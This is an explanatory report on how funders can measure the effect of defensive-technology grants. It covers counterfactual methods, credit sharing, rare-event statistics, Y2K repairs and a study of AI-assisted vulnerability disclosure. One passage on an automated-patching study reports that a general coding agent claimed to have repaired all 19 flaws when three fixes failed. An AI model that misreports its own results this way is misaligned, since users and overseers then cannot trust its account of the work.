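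The Air Force study gives some reason to suspect that winners would have patented more even without the award. Howell and colleagues compared near-equal applicants and found no effect of conventional awards on patenting, while the National Academies found much more patenting among winners across all the military services. The two studies cover different sets of firms, so both findings could be right. But if winners patent more than the average contractor and no more than the firms they narrowly beat, much of the difference between winners and the average contractor probably existed before the award.

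The committee's records were also incomplete. Its investment database includes only announced deals, and the public cannot see patents on classified inventions. The missing patents would matter a lot for some defensive technologies.

### Rejected applicants, and the grantees' own word

Rejected applicants are in one way a better comparison group than firms picked from a database, because they wanted the grant enough to apply. But the funder judged them to be weaker than the grantees, so comparing the two groups far from the cut-off assumes that the funder has no skill at choosing, which few funders would accept.

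Asking grantees what they would have done without the money is the cheapest method, but it is reliable only if they know the answer and give it truthfully. A founder may not know whether she would have hired her third engineer anyway, and if she hopes to apply again, she may overstate the grant's effect.

The UK's Cyber Runway shows how far these weaker methods can disagree. The programme gives coaching, workshops and introductions to young cyber security firms, and had 311 participants over four years. *Evaluation of the Cyber Runway programme* (2025), by KPMG for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), includes several estimates of the jobs the programme added at each firm.

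| Method | Jobs added per firm |
|---|---|
| Company accounts, participants against rejected applicants, 2022/23 | 2.9 |
| Survey, participants' own estimate of the programme's share | 1.9, or about 1 after allowing for displacement |
| Survey, participants against rejected applicants | about 1.7 |
| End-of-programme survey, participants' own estimate, 2022/23 | 0.2 |

The highest estimate is more than 14 times the lowest, although both concern the 2022/23 intake. The highest comes from difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. Participants gained an average of 3.0 employees from the year before the programme to the year after, while rejected applicants gained 0.1. The method allows for different starting sizes, but it assumes that both groups would have grown by the same amount without the programme. Cyber Runway chose firms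 partly for the sustainability of their business and their ability to use its support, so participants would probably have grown faster than rejected applicants anyway.

The groups are also small, with 65 participants and 24 rejected applicants in the accounts for that year. One firm told KPMG that it had grown from 10–15 people to 45–50. If it was among the 65, its growth alone raised the group's average by about half a job.

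The lowest estimate is even more fragile. The end-of-programme survey found 3.9 added jobs in total and an average of 0.2 per firm, which implies that about 20 firms answered. Five per cent of participants reported any increase, so the estimate may come from a single firm. The survey also covered only the period up to the end of the programme, before many firms would have had time to hire.

The two middle estimates are similar, but they rely on the same participants' answers, so they are not independent checks on each other. The rejected applicants are a weak comparison here too. KPMG sent its survey to 239 of them, but several of the percentages it reports for this group (63, 50, 38 and 25) are consistent with only eight respondents.

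Displacement means that some new jobs at one firm replace jobs at its competitors, so the country gains fewer jobs than the firm does. KPMG roughly halved the participants' own estimate to allow for this. It concluded that the programme had helped firms to grow, but only slightly. That seems right. The effect was perhaps one job per firm, and possibly none.

None of these studies of business support measured whether anyone was better protected. Job growth doesn't show this, because a security firm can triple its staff by selling a product that stops no attacks, and a free tool can protect thousands of people without its maker employing anyone. Funders can still use the same study designs, with adoption or coverage as the outcome instead of jobs and patents. They need to save the score, rank and contact details of every applicant, including unsuccessful ones, and ask for permission to follow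 up. This takes almost no effort at the time of the award, and the records are often impossible to reconstruct later.

### When another funder would have paid

Comparison groups work best for programmes with many similar grants. A foundation that has made a single £1 million grant for a memory-error tool has to reason about that case alone, and usually has to estimate how likely the same outcome would have been without the grant.

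If there was a 50 per cent chance that another funder would have paid for the same tool at the same time, the grant's expected additionality is 50 per cent. The foundation can then expect to attribute 20 of the 40 important projects' use of the tool to its grant, and its cost per additional project rises from £25,000 to £50,000.

The 50 per cent should come from evidence if possible. The foundation could check how many of 20 comparable teams it turned down got money elsewhere. If ten did, the estimate would be 50 per cent. This may understate the funded team's chance of getting other money, since teams that one funder rejects are probably less attractive to others. The foundation could also ask applicants where else they have applied, though they may hide other applications if they think disclosing them would hurt their chances. Other funders have less reason to give misleading answers, and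 calling them before the award would often settle the question.

If the other funder would have paid for the tool, the grant frees £1 million of that funder's money for its next project. Suppose that project is worth 60 per cent as much as the tool. The grant's expected value is then 80 per cent of the tool's value (0.5 × 100 per cent + 0.5 × 60 per cent). A foundation that cares about the total good done by all funders may prefer this figure for choosing between grants. It should still report the tool's additionality as 50 per cent, because the other 30 percentage points come from a project that it did not fund and may know nothing about.

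### When the tool would have come later

Often a tool would have been built without the grant, but later. Suppose that 10 important projects use the tool in its first year, 20 in its second, 30 in its third and 40 in each of the next three years, after which something better replaces it. That is 180 project-years of use over six years.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
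| Projects using the tool, with the grant | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 180 |
| Projects using the tool, without the grant | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| Difference | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 80 |

If the tool would have arrived two years later without the grant and spread just as fast, the grant added 80 project-years, or 44 per cent of the total. This equals the two-year delay multiplied by the full level of 40 projects. The shortcut works for any pattern of growth, as long as the delayed tool also reaches its full level before the period ends.

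Another funder might have paid for the projects, but later. If there is an even chance of this and the delay would have been two years, the grant adds 80 project-years where the other funder would have paid and all 180 where it would not. The average is 130, so additionality is 72 per cent. With no delay, it would be 50 per cent.

Timing may matter more than these calculations suggest. Two extra years of protection prevent little harm in a quiet period but could prevent a great deal if an attacker discovers the same class of flaw during that time. A funder has to guess in advance what will happen in those two years, but an evaluator can check afterward.

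### When two funders claim the same tool

Now suppose that the foundation pays for the tool and a second funder pays engineers to help maintainers install it. Forty important projects adopt it, and none would have done so without both grants. Each funder can truthfully say that its money was necessary for all 40 adoptions, and each claims all 40 in its annual report. A donor who adds up the two reports will count 80 protected projects when there are only 40.

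The Shapley value divides the 40 between the funders. Each funder's share is the increase that occurs when it joins, averaged over every possible order in which the funders could join one at a time.

Funder's share = sum over all orders of (result after it joins − result just before) ÷ number of orders

If the foundation joins first, it adds nothing and the other funder adds 40. If the other funder joins first, the foundation adds 40. Each funder adds 20 on average. The table shows the same calculation for two other situations.

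| Situation | Foundation alone | Second funder alone | Both | Credit each would claim | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are essential | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 and 40 | 20 and 20 |
| The foundation could achieve a little alone | 10 | 0 | 40 | 40 and 30 | 25 and 15 |
| Either would have paid for everything | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 and 0 | 20 and 20 |

The shares always add up to the real total, while the funders' own claims can add up to more or less than that. In the last row, each funder could truthfully say that it made no difference, even though 40 projects have the tool.

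The main objection is that a fair division of credit is a poor guide to what a funder should do next. Suppose the second funder has already committed its money, and the foundation must choose between joining it and backing a different tool that would protect 30 projects. The foundation's Shapley share of the joint project is 20 projects, so if it decided by that share, it would back the other tool. But joining would protect 40 additional projects, ten more than the other tool would.

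Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that the usual reasoning sometimes leads funders to a worse result. Suppose a joint program would protect 40 projects but needs two funders, neither of whom has committed, and each could protect 25 projects alone. Each funder reasons that the program would protect nothing without them, credits themselves with all 40 projects, and joins. Together they protect 40 projects when they could have protected 50 separately. If they had used Shapley values, each would have been credited with only 20 projects for joining and would have chosen to work alone. Shapley values are therefore useful to funders planning together, but they can mislead a funder whose partners have already decided.

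The calculation is also difficult in practice because it needs a result for every combination of funders, and only one combination ever happens. Alpha-Omega's work in 2024 had three corporate funders, which makes eight possible combinations, counting the one with no funders. An evaluator would have to guess the results of seven. The answer also depends on who counts as a contributor. If the volunteers who maintain the 40 projects are counted as a third contributor, just as essential as the two funders, each share in the first row falls from 20 to about 13.

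In an annual report, a funder could reasonably give the full total and name everyone who was essential, without dividing it among them. When deciding on the next grant, it should use the additional effect its own grant would have, given what others have already promised.

### When general models catch up

Even without the grant, a company may release a general-purpose AI model that does the same job as a funded AI tool. This possibility hardly arises for lamps or vaccines. The AI Cyber Challenge is a good test case because researchers have since compared its systems with general coding agents, which are programs that let an AI model read files, edit code and run tests by itself on almost any software task.

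In March 2026, seven months after DARPA announced the winners, *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and rebuilt versions of the finalists' main repair designs on 19 Java flaws from the contest. The study ran the rebuilt designs with two AI models, and the best combination repaired 13 of the 19 flaws. Claude Code repaired 16.

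It had claimed success on all 19, and the researchers found the three failures only by running the full tests themselves. It also used the most computing. Some of the specialised designs repaired two flaws that it could not. The researchers rebuilt the designs, so a finalist could fairly object that its real system might have done better.

In September 2026, Shen, Li and colleagues answered that objection in *PatchBench* by running the actual systems of the top three teams. They set 213 repair tasks in C and C++ software, and moved old flaws into newer, altered code so that models could not reproduce a repair they had seen in training. A repair had to stop the original crash and related ones without changing the program's normal behaviour.

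| System | Kind | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | General agent | 59.2 per cent |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | General agent | 58.2 per cent |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | General agent | 56.8 per cent |
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta, first place) | Contest system | 48.4 per cent |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits, second place) | Contest system | 42.7 per cent |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | General agent | 42.3 per cent |
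| RoboDuck (Theori, third place) | Contest system | 29.6 per cent |

The software the teams built around the models now seems to hold the models back. The contest systems did not lose because of old models, since Buttercup and RoboDuck also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Atlantis used both that and Claude Opus 4.8, with up to four times the budget of the others. Shen and colleagues explain that parts of Atlantis were designed for weaker models and follow fixed steps, and that one part can change only a single function in each repair. RoboDuck sometimes ends a run early, and Buttercup produced no repair in nearly a quarter of the tasks because it could not find the relevant code.

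OpenAI and Coefficient Giving helped fund the research, and OpenAI's model ranked first. The result does not seem to depend on OpenAI's funding, since an agent running Anthropic's model came close behind. Team Atlanta itself reported in March 2026 that general agents with the best models now do well at repairing the flaws used in the contest, and that the choice of model matters more than the software around it.

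The GPT-5 row is the most useful for estimating what would have happened without the contest. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the month DARPA announced the winners. Inside a general agent, it did about as well as Buttercup, the second-placed system, did with a model from a year later. A maintainer with no access to the contest systems could therefore have had roughly Buttercup's repair skill almost immediately by paying for a commercial model.

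In these tests, each system had to repair a flaw and was given an input that triggers it. Finding flaws is harder for general agents. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 repaired about 84 per cent of flaws when it received the crashing input. When it also had to find a flaw, it produced a repair that passed the project's tests in only about 38 per cent of cases, or about 63 per cent without a spending cap. The contest systems combine AI with fuzzing, so their advantage may last longer in finding flaws than in repairing them. Even there it may not last very long, because Anthropic has already used a general model to find old flaws that years of automatic testing had missed.

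A funder can estimate the grant's effect from the adoption figures for the delayed tool. Suppose a general agent becomes as good as the invented tool after two years. If every project would then have used the general agent, the grant added only the first two years of use, which is 30 of the 180 project-years, or 17 per cent. If only half of the projects would have switched, perhaps because the others could not pay, the grant added those 30 project-years plus half of the remaining 150, for a total of 105, or 58 per cent. The estimate depends on more than the general agent's skill, since a free tool may still reach maintainers who would never have bought the alternative.

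Some results of a grant outlast the tool it funded. Flaws that the contest teams repaired stay repaired, and projects can keep the fuzzing harnesses the teams gave them. The contest's planted flaws also serve as a test for later systems, including the general agents that outperformed the contest's own designs.

Before awarding a grant for an AI tool, a funder should run the best general agent on the same task with a realistic budget and save the result. Repeating the test when the tool is released, and every six months after that, would show when the general agent catches up with the tool. The funder would then have an early reason to move money from building the tool to getting its repairs accepted and installed.

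## Why avoided harm is so hard to observe

By this stage, an evaluator may know how many people use a funded tool and roughly how much of that use the grant caused. To tell whether anyone is safer, they also need to know how many attacks, infections or accidents the tool prevented. Nobody can count these directly, because prevented events leave no victims or repair bills. Evaluators usually look instead for a fall in the harm that still happens, but many things can hide such a fall.

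### Rare disasters

Some harms happen too rarely for a decline to be visible. If a disaster strikes a country once every ten years on average and a funded tool halves that rate, an evaluator might hope to prove the effect by pointing to a long run of years without a disaster.

The evaluator can calculate how long the run must be using the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If a period averages m events, the distribution gives the chance of seeing exactly k.

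Chance of exactly k events = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

Here e is a fixed number, about 2.718, and k! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to k. When k is zero, m^k and k! both equal 1, so the chance of no events is e^(−m).

At the old rate of 0.1 disasters a year, the country would suffer three in 30 years on average, and the chance of none would be e^(−3), or 5 per cent. Researchers conventionally reject an explanation if it would produce such an extreme result no more than 5 per cent of the time, so after 30 quiet years the evaluator could reject the claim that the old rate still applies. But the chance of ten quiet years would be e^(−1), or 37 per cent, even if the tool were useless.

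Even a tool that halved the rate of disasters would probably fail the 30-year test. The expected number of disasters over the 30 years would be 1.5, and the chance of none would be e^(−1.5), or 22 per cent. In the other 78 per cent of cases, at least one disaster would occur and the evaluator could not reject the old rate.

A test's power is the chance that it detects a real effect, and researchers usually want it to be at least 80 per cent. To reach that level, the evaluator has to watch for longer and allow for some disasters. The chance of seeing no more than a certain number of disasters is the sum of the formula's results for zero, one, two and so on, up to that number.

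| Years watched | Average number of disasters, old rate | Average number, halved rate | Most disasters that still count as success | Chance that a useless tool passes | Chance that a working tool passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 5 per cent | 22 per cent |
| 63 | 6.3 | 3.15 | 2 | 5 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 106 | 10.6 | 5.3 | 5 | 5 per cent | 56 per cent |
| 195 | 19.5 | 9.75 | 12 | 5 per cent | 81 per cent |

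The test therefore takes about 200 years if the evaluator already knows the old rate. An evaluator who had to measure that rate in an identical country without the tool would need to observe both countries for more than 350 years, and no threat stays the same for that long.

Observing more places provides more evidence if disasters strike them separately. In principle, observing 195 similar cities for one year provides as much evidence as observing one city for 195 years. This does not work for a pandemic, which may reach all the cities at once and so count as a single event.

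Even a large survey can include few victims of a particular type of attack. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covers 2,112 UK businesses, but only about 1 per cent of them, or around 20 firms, reported a ransomware attack, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. DSIT says that the costliest cyber crimes are "persistently difficult to measure robustly within a survey of this size".

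### Frequent harms

The test depends on the number of events, so the time it takes depends on how often the harm occurs. Detecting a halving requires a period in which about 20 events would normally occur, which is two or three days for a harm that happens 3,000 times a year. At the same rate, detecting a reduction of one tenth would require about 600 expected events, which would take less than two and a half months.

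Many cyber crimes are much more common than that. DSIT estimates that UK businesses experience 5.19 million a year, nearly all of them phishing, which uses fake messages or websites to trick staff. Denial-of-service attacks overwhelm a website or network with traffic, and Professional Security's article on a 2019 study of them puts the number at 30,000 to 50,000 a day. With so many attacks to count, the researchers could see the effects of police action within weeks. According to Glasgow City of Science and Innovation, arrests reduced attacks for only about two weeks, but taking down the infrastructure of people selling attacks had a far more noticeable effect.

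Real events do not arrive as steadily as the Poisson formula assumes. Attacks come in waves and flu peaks in winter, so an evaluator needs a comparison group and a longer period than the formula suggests. That period is still only months or a few years. Many defensive grants address both a frequent harm and a rare one.

| Grant | Frequent harm | Rare harm |
|---|---|---|
| Far-UVC lamps | Colds and flu | A new pandemic |
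| Repairing software flaws | Routine break-ins | An attack that cuts off a country's electricity |
| Household water tests | Stomach infections | Deliberate poisoning of a city's supply |
| Screening DNA orders | None | Release of a virus made from ordered DNA |

Biological detectors that have never been exposed to a real attack fall into the same category as DNA screening. For lamps, a fall in flu is useful evidence of how well they would work in a pandemic, provided that the new virus spreads through the air and the lamps inactivate it equally well. For software, records of the flaws that attackers have exploited can help evaluators, but routine break-ins are a weaker guide to the worst attacks, because the people behind those attacks may have more skill and patience.

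Frequent harms also tend to be small. In DSIT's survey, the median business reported that its most disruptive breach cost £0, while the most expensive 5 per cent cost £4,000 or more. A tool could prevent a third of all incidents without preventing the few that cause most of the damage.

### Missing reports

Evaluators can count only the harm that victims notice and disclose. Among UK businesses that identified a breach or attack, 40 per cent reported the most disruptive one to anyone outside the organisation. Most of the others thought it too minor to report, and 10 per cent of them did not know whom to tell.

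The FBI once had an unusual chance to check how many ransomware victims stay silent. In January 2023 it revealed that its agents had spent seven months inside the systems of Hive, a ransomware gang, and could see whom it had attacked. *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (Axios, 2023) gives the FBI director's estimate that only 20 per cent of those victims had reported a problem to law enforcement. According to *Stakeholders highlight ransomware trends under limited visibility* (Friedman, 2023), US officials believed a few months later that ransomware attacks had fallen since 2021 but could not be certain.

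A change in the share of attacks that victims report can make a successful defence look like a failure. If attacks drop from 1,000 to 800 a year while the share reported rises from 20 to 30 per cent, reports go up from 200 to 240. A low reporting rate would not matter much if it stayed constant, because reports would fall in proportion to attacks.

Reporting can change a lot in a year. Among UK charities that reported a breach externally, the share that told the data protection regulator rose from 5 to 16 per cent, while the share of all charities that identified a breach hardly changed, going from 30 to 28 per cent. The 16 per cent figure is uncertain because it comes from only 91 charities, but an analyst who saw only the regulator's files could easily have mistaken the increase for a rise in attacks.

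Some tools increase the number of recorded breaches. If a foundation pays for software that detects intruders, the software's users will discover break-ins they would otherwise have missed. DSIT suspects that small firms identify fewer breaches than large ones partly because they have less sophisticated monitoring. For a detection tool, an evaluator could instead measure how long intruders stay in a system before someone notices them.

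### Attackers who go elsewhere

Human attackers respond to defences. When police close a booter, a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, its customers can look for another. *Evidence based policing (of booters)* (2022), a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that after a big operation in 2018, attacks took about six weeks to return to their previous level. An evaluator who stopped counting after a month would have mistaken a temporary drop for a lasting one.

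Attackers who switch targets can also make a tool look much better than it is. Suppose ten similar firms suffer a total of 100 attacks a month, and five of them install a new tool. Attacks on those five fall from 50 to 10, but the attackers redirect 30 of the 40 failed attacks to the other five firms, which now suffer 80.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Five firms with the tool | 50 | 10 |
| Five firms without it | 50 | 80 |
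| All ten firms | 100 | 90 |

An evaluator who compares the two groups after the change would conclude that the tool prevents 88 per cent of attacks (70 ÷ 80), although the total has fallen by only 10 per cent. Difference-in-differences would not solve the problem, because it assumes that the tool does not affect the untreated firms. The evaluator needs the total number of attacks on everyone the attackers might target, or a comparison group they would not switch to, such as firms in a country where they do not operate.

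Comparing firms with and without a tool can also underestimate its benefit. If enough targets install the tool, attackers may give up on that kind of attack, which also protects firms without the tool and shrinks the difference between the groups. Lamps are easier to evaluate in this respect because germs do not choose their victims.

### Several defences, and unknown users

When harm does fall, there are usually several possible causes. The share of UK businesses reporting ransomware fell from 3 per cent to 1 per cent in a year. Among businesses with fewer than ten staff, the share requiring two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) rose from 35 to 43 per cent over the same period, and more of them hired outside security firms. But slightly larger businesses became less likely to have a formal security policy. Ransomware gangs may also have changed their methods or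 moved to other countries, and the survey cannot separate these explanations.

Police often deliberately combine tactics. *Assessing the Aftermath*, by Vu, Collier and colleagues, examines a campaign against booters that began in December 2022, in which police forces in several countries attacked the sites' infrastructure and tried to influence users online. Combining methods may well be sensible policing, but it makes it harder to learn which one to fund next time.

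Overlapping defences also make it harder to divide credit. If two tools each stop half of all attacks, independently of each other, together they stop 75 per cent. Whichever tool is deployed second adds only 25 percentage points, although it is as effective as the first.

Evaluators often do not know which organisations use a free tool. Nobody has a list of everyone who uses curl, so even a complete record of attacks would not show whether people with a repaired version suffered fewer. The evaluator can look only at total attacks on users and non-users together, which dilutes the effect. Suppose the invented memory-error tool, which covers 4 per cent of the 1,000 important projects, halved attacks on the projects it covers. If attackers targeted all the projects equally, total attacks would fall by 2 per cent. Detecting that fall would take about 15,000 expected attacks. If the evaluator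 knew which 40 projects used the tool, about 20 expected attacks on those projects would be enough.

### Secret results and late benefits

Defenders sometimes have good reason to hide their success. For seven months, the FBI secretly gave victims of the Hive ransomware gang the keys to unlock their files. The Record reports that the FBI offered keys to more than 1,300 victims and prevented at least $130 million in ransom payments. If the FBI had announced this at the time, the gang would have cut off its access. An outsider reviewing the FBI's work in the autumn of 2022 would have seen a gang still attacking hospitals and schools.

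The $130 million is the FBI's own figure, and it may be too high because some victims might have refused to pay or restored their files from backups. Agencies are also more likely to publicise secret operations that succeed than those that fail, so the published cases may overstate how often they succeed. A funder could ask someone with security clearance to review all such projects and publish only the totals.

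Other benefits take years to arrive. The UK's chip programme had no product on sale after about six years, and the delay can be much longer. In the 1960s and 1970s, programmers saved expensive computer storage by writing years with two digits, and most people expected to replace the programs before 2000. If a foundation had paid programmers in 1970 to use four digits, an evaluator in 1990 would have found extra costs and no benefit.

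### The year 2000 repairs

Many of those programs were still running in the late 1990s, and some would read "00" as 1900. Governments and companies around the world checked, rewrote and replaced their systems. The Conversation puts the cost at around $300 billion, and other estimates go up to $500 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the money prevented a disaster or was mostly wasted.

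Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the spending on Y2K repairs was wasted. His main evidence is that countries and organisations that did little to prepare had few problems. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. A British task force told travellers to avoid Italy for five weeks around the new year, but nothing serious happened there. Small businesses and schools that had made no repairs also reopened with few difficulties.

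Quiggin also says that the evidence was available in advance. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and the consulting firm Gartner had predicted that 35 per cent of failures would happen in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Since no critical system had failed in 1999, the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. Quiggin had made the sceptical case in a newspaper in September 1999, so his argument did not rest only on hindsight. He would have repaired the few systems that had to run without interruption and fixed the rest only if they failed.

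He argues that managers overspent to avoid blame. A manager who skipped the repairs risked a lawsuit if anything broke, while one who paid for too many could always argue that the repairs had worked. Funders of any defence should worry about this argument, because it lets them count a quiet year as a success and a bad year as proof that they need more money.

In *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), John Koskinen, who led the White House's Y2K effort, said that the quiet new year showed that the repairs had succeeded. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the estimated $100 billion the United States had spent was necessary. The committee called the lack of trouble abroad "somewhat surprising". It suggested that outsiders had known little about how much other countries relied on computers, and had underestimated how many repairs those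 countries made in the last two months of 1999. It also suggested that late starters had learned from the countries that went first, and that many had set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem.

These replies challenge the use of Italy as a comparison group. For that comparison to work, Italy must have been about as exposed as the United States, made few repairs and not benefited from other countries' repairs. Quiggin answers that computers were widely used in Italy and that countries with older systems should have had more trouble. He also argues that if the early starters' solutions could be copied cheaply, Australia should have copied them. That is good advice for one country, but some country had to develop the solutions first.

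The comparison also requires equally good reporting everywhere. According to the committee, 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had found many. In one serious British failure, reported by Gulf Times, a computer system used in nine hospitals began miscalculating women's dates of birth in January 2000. More than 150 pregnant women received wrong test results, and some were wrongly told they did not need further tests for Down's syndrome. The hospitals learned of the fault only after a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies born with the condition. Waiting to fix systems until they fail is reasonable only if someone notices the failures before they hurt people.

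Both sides are probably right about different parts of the spending. Quiggin accepts that the repairs prevented some relatively minor problems, and he supports vigorous work on critical systems. His case is strongest for chips embedded in equipment such as lifts. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 per cent of these to fail, but by the end of 1999 testing had cut the forecast to 0.001 per cent. The research firm IDC estimated that the world had overspent by about $70 billion, according to Computerworld. If the total was $300 billion, that would be almost a quarter of the spending.

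Organisations preparing for Y2K could have collected better evidence at little cost by keeping copies of a random sample of their unrepaired programs, setting the clocks forward and counting the failures. Australia's official account of its Y2K programme, which cost an estimated A$12 billion, was 17 pages long and did not compare the benefits with the costs. A funder of software repairs can run a similar test today by saving the unrepaired version and attacking a copy of it.

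### Counting cyber incidents as diseases

Better data would remove some of these obstacles. The Computing Research Association's *Lessons for Cybersecurity from the American Public Health System* (2025) notes that public health officials measure populations, outcomes and vectors, the routes by which a disease spreads. In *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity*, Dykstra and Yurcik (2026) go further and propose a national Cyber Public Health System for the United States. They model it on the work of John Snow, the doctor who mapped cholera deaths in London in 1854 and found them clustered around one water pump.

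They argue that nobody could draw such a map for cyber attacks. Experts disagree on whether the population at risk is people, devices, networks or organisations, so they cannot calculate a rate. Organisations define breaches differently and generally report them only if they choose to. As a result, nobody knows how many data breaches occurred last year, or whether the country is safer than the year before.

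Dykstra and Yurcik want the federal government to set common definitions, collect and publish the data, and pay for research. They would track successful attacks, the time taken to detect break-ins, the number of known flaws in software in use, and the adoption of effective defences. They do not expect companies to build such a system, because most of the benefit would go to others. They also point out that people can wipe and restart an infected computer, which makes it easier to run controlled experiments on defences than on treatments for patients.

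The system would help most with frequent harms. More complete reporting would make trends easier to trust, and national totals would show whether attackers had merely switched targets. If it also recorded which defences each victim had installed, evaluators could compare users of a free tool with non-users.

Better records would help much less with rare disasters. If an event happens once a decade, an evaluator would still need about 200 years of perfect records to tell whether the risk had fallen. Officials also couldn't count intrusions that nobody has noticed, and skilled spying is harder to detect than measles. Attackers could also read the published statistics and avoid the defences that work best.

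Dykstra and Yurcik call the parallel with public health "imperfect". They cite an estimate that public health accounts for 25 of the more than 30 years that Americans have gained in life expectancy since 1900. Much of that gain came from vaccines and clean water, so the estimate doesn't show what data collection alone can achieve. Good records also don't guarantee good decisions. They write that success against infectious disease led the United States to cut spending on controlling it, which contributed to a resurgence of tuberculosis.

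If such a system were introduced, cyber crime would at first seem to get much worse. If victims reported 80 per cent of 1,000 attacks, compared with 20 per cent before, the official count would jump from 200 to 800 even though the number of attacks had not changed. The government would need to run the old count alongside the new one for a few years. Otherwise, nobody could use the figures to judge a tool released during the change.

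## What a study of Project Glasswing shows about attacks on software

Nobody has a full count of cyber attacks, but software flaws have a public register. A flaw disclosed by a company or an outside researcher normally receives a CVE, a standard identifier with a date, the affected product and a severity score. Separate catalogues list the flaws that attackers are known to have used. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) combines these records to test whether helping defenders changed what attackers did, which very few evaluations of defensive technology have attempted. The working paper came out in November 2026, and nobody seems to have replicated it or published a direct critique yet.

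### The programme

The help came from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, it solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises that no model could solve a year earlier. It also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, although nobody was defending the network.

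Anthropic launched the project on 7 April 2026 with twelve partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name. The partners received no cash, but an evaluator can treat the free use, worth up to $100 million, much like a grant. IBM joined in May. On 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company began extending access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

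Chinese firms could not join at any stage. Since September 2025, Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from using any of its models. The ban came seven months before the launch and was unrelated to the security of any particular firm's software, so Mosk had a group of technology companies that never received the help.

### The comparison

The data cover 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. Of these, 176,384 have CVEs and 720 appear only in China's national database. The treated group is the 12 launch partners plus IBM. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small makers of internet routers.

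Mosk used difference-in-differences on the six months before and the six months after the launch. Before the launch, the average Glasswing firm disclosed 29 flaws a month and the average Chinese firm fewer than one, so he used logarithms to compare proportional growth.

log(1 + N) = the firm's usual level + the month's usual level + β × access

Here N is the number of flaws in a firm's products published that month, and access is 1 once the firm has the model and 0 otherwise. The estimate of β is 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, the firms with access disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than they would have if they had followed the Chinese trend.

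This calculation assumes that the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. In the months before the launch, the gap between them changed no more than chance could explain, though a test with 13 Glasswing firms could easily miss a modest trend. When Mosk reran the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect. When he extended the data back to January 2024 and allowed the Glasswing firms their own trend, they grew almost 2 per cent a month faster than the Chinese firms, and the estimated effect of access fell to about 100 per cent.

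Chinese firms published more flaws in their own products after the launch, 62 a month compared with 46, and outside researchers also published more flaws in Chinese products. These increases suggest that the Chinese government did not start holding flaws back, which was a concern because Chinese law already requires companies to report them to a ministry within two days.

Other American models complicate the estimate more, because Chinese firms could not use those either. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 to the public in February 2026. When Mosk controlled separately for the months since then, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview fell from 120 per cent to about 63 per cent. That may be too low, because partners were already using Mythos Preview in March and the control would have absorbed some of its effect. Even so, the 120 per cent probably includes the effects of other models.

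As a check, he compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe, which could use other American models. Some of these firms may have joined Glasswing in June, so this comparison ends in May. The increase was smaller, about 40 per cent, and the evidence for it is weaker. The increase relative to the Chinese firms was also smaller in those first two months than it became later.

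At least one of the 26 seems to have had the model before June. Anthropic reported on 22 May that Cloudflare, which helps run and protect websites, had used it to find 2,000 bugs. Other firms in the group may be among the organisations that Anthropic did not name. If so, the check partly compares firms that had access with others that also had it, and the true effect is larger than 40 per cent.

### More flaws, fixed as quickly

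The increase included serious flaws. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their expected level, and disclosures of flaws that an attacker could use over the internet without a password roughly doubled. The firms do not seem to have been clearing out old reports, because the typical time between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22.

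Most of the extra flaws came from a few firms. Google's monthly average rose from 70 published flaws before the launch to 671 from June to September, and Microsoft's rose from about 100 to 592. The Linux Foundation's average barely changed, and JPMorganChase, also a partner, published no flaws at any time. Giving every flaw equal weight, instead of every firm, produces an estimate of about triple the expected number.

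Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) reports a similar jump. Epoch, which tracks AI progress, counted about 1,500 high- and critical-severity flaws from notable organisations in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the announcement of Mythos Preview. This supports Mosk's count, though both rely on the same public register. Epoch had no comparison group and notes that OpenAI was running a similar effort, so it is unclear from its figures how much of the jump Glasswing caused.

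Finding more flaws could have overwhelmed the people who repair them. To test this, Mosk used records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' reports to software makers and notes when they issue a fix. The Glasswing firms fixed these flaws at least as fast as before, relative to other vendors, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. The organisations that package Linux for users also kept up, with a typical delay of one day.

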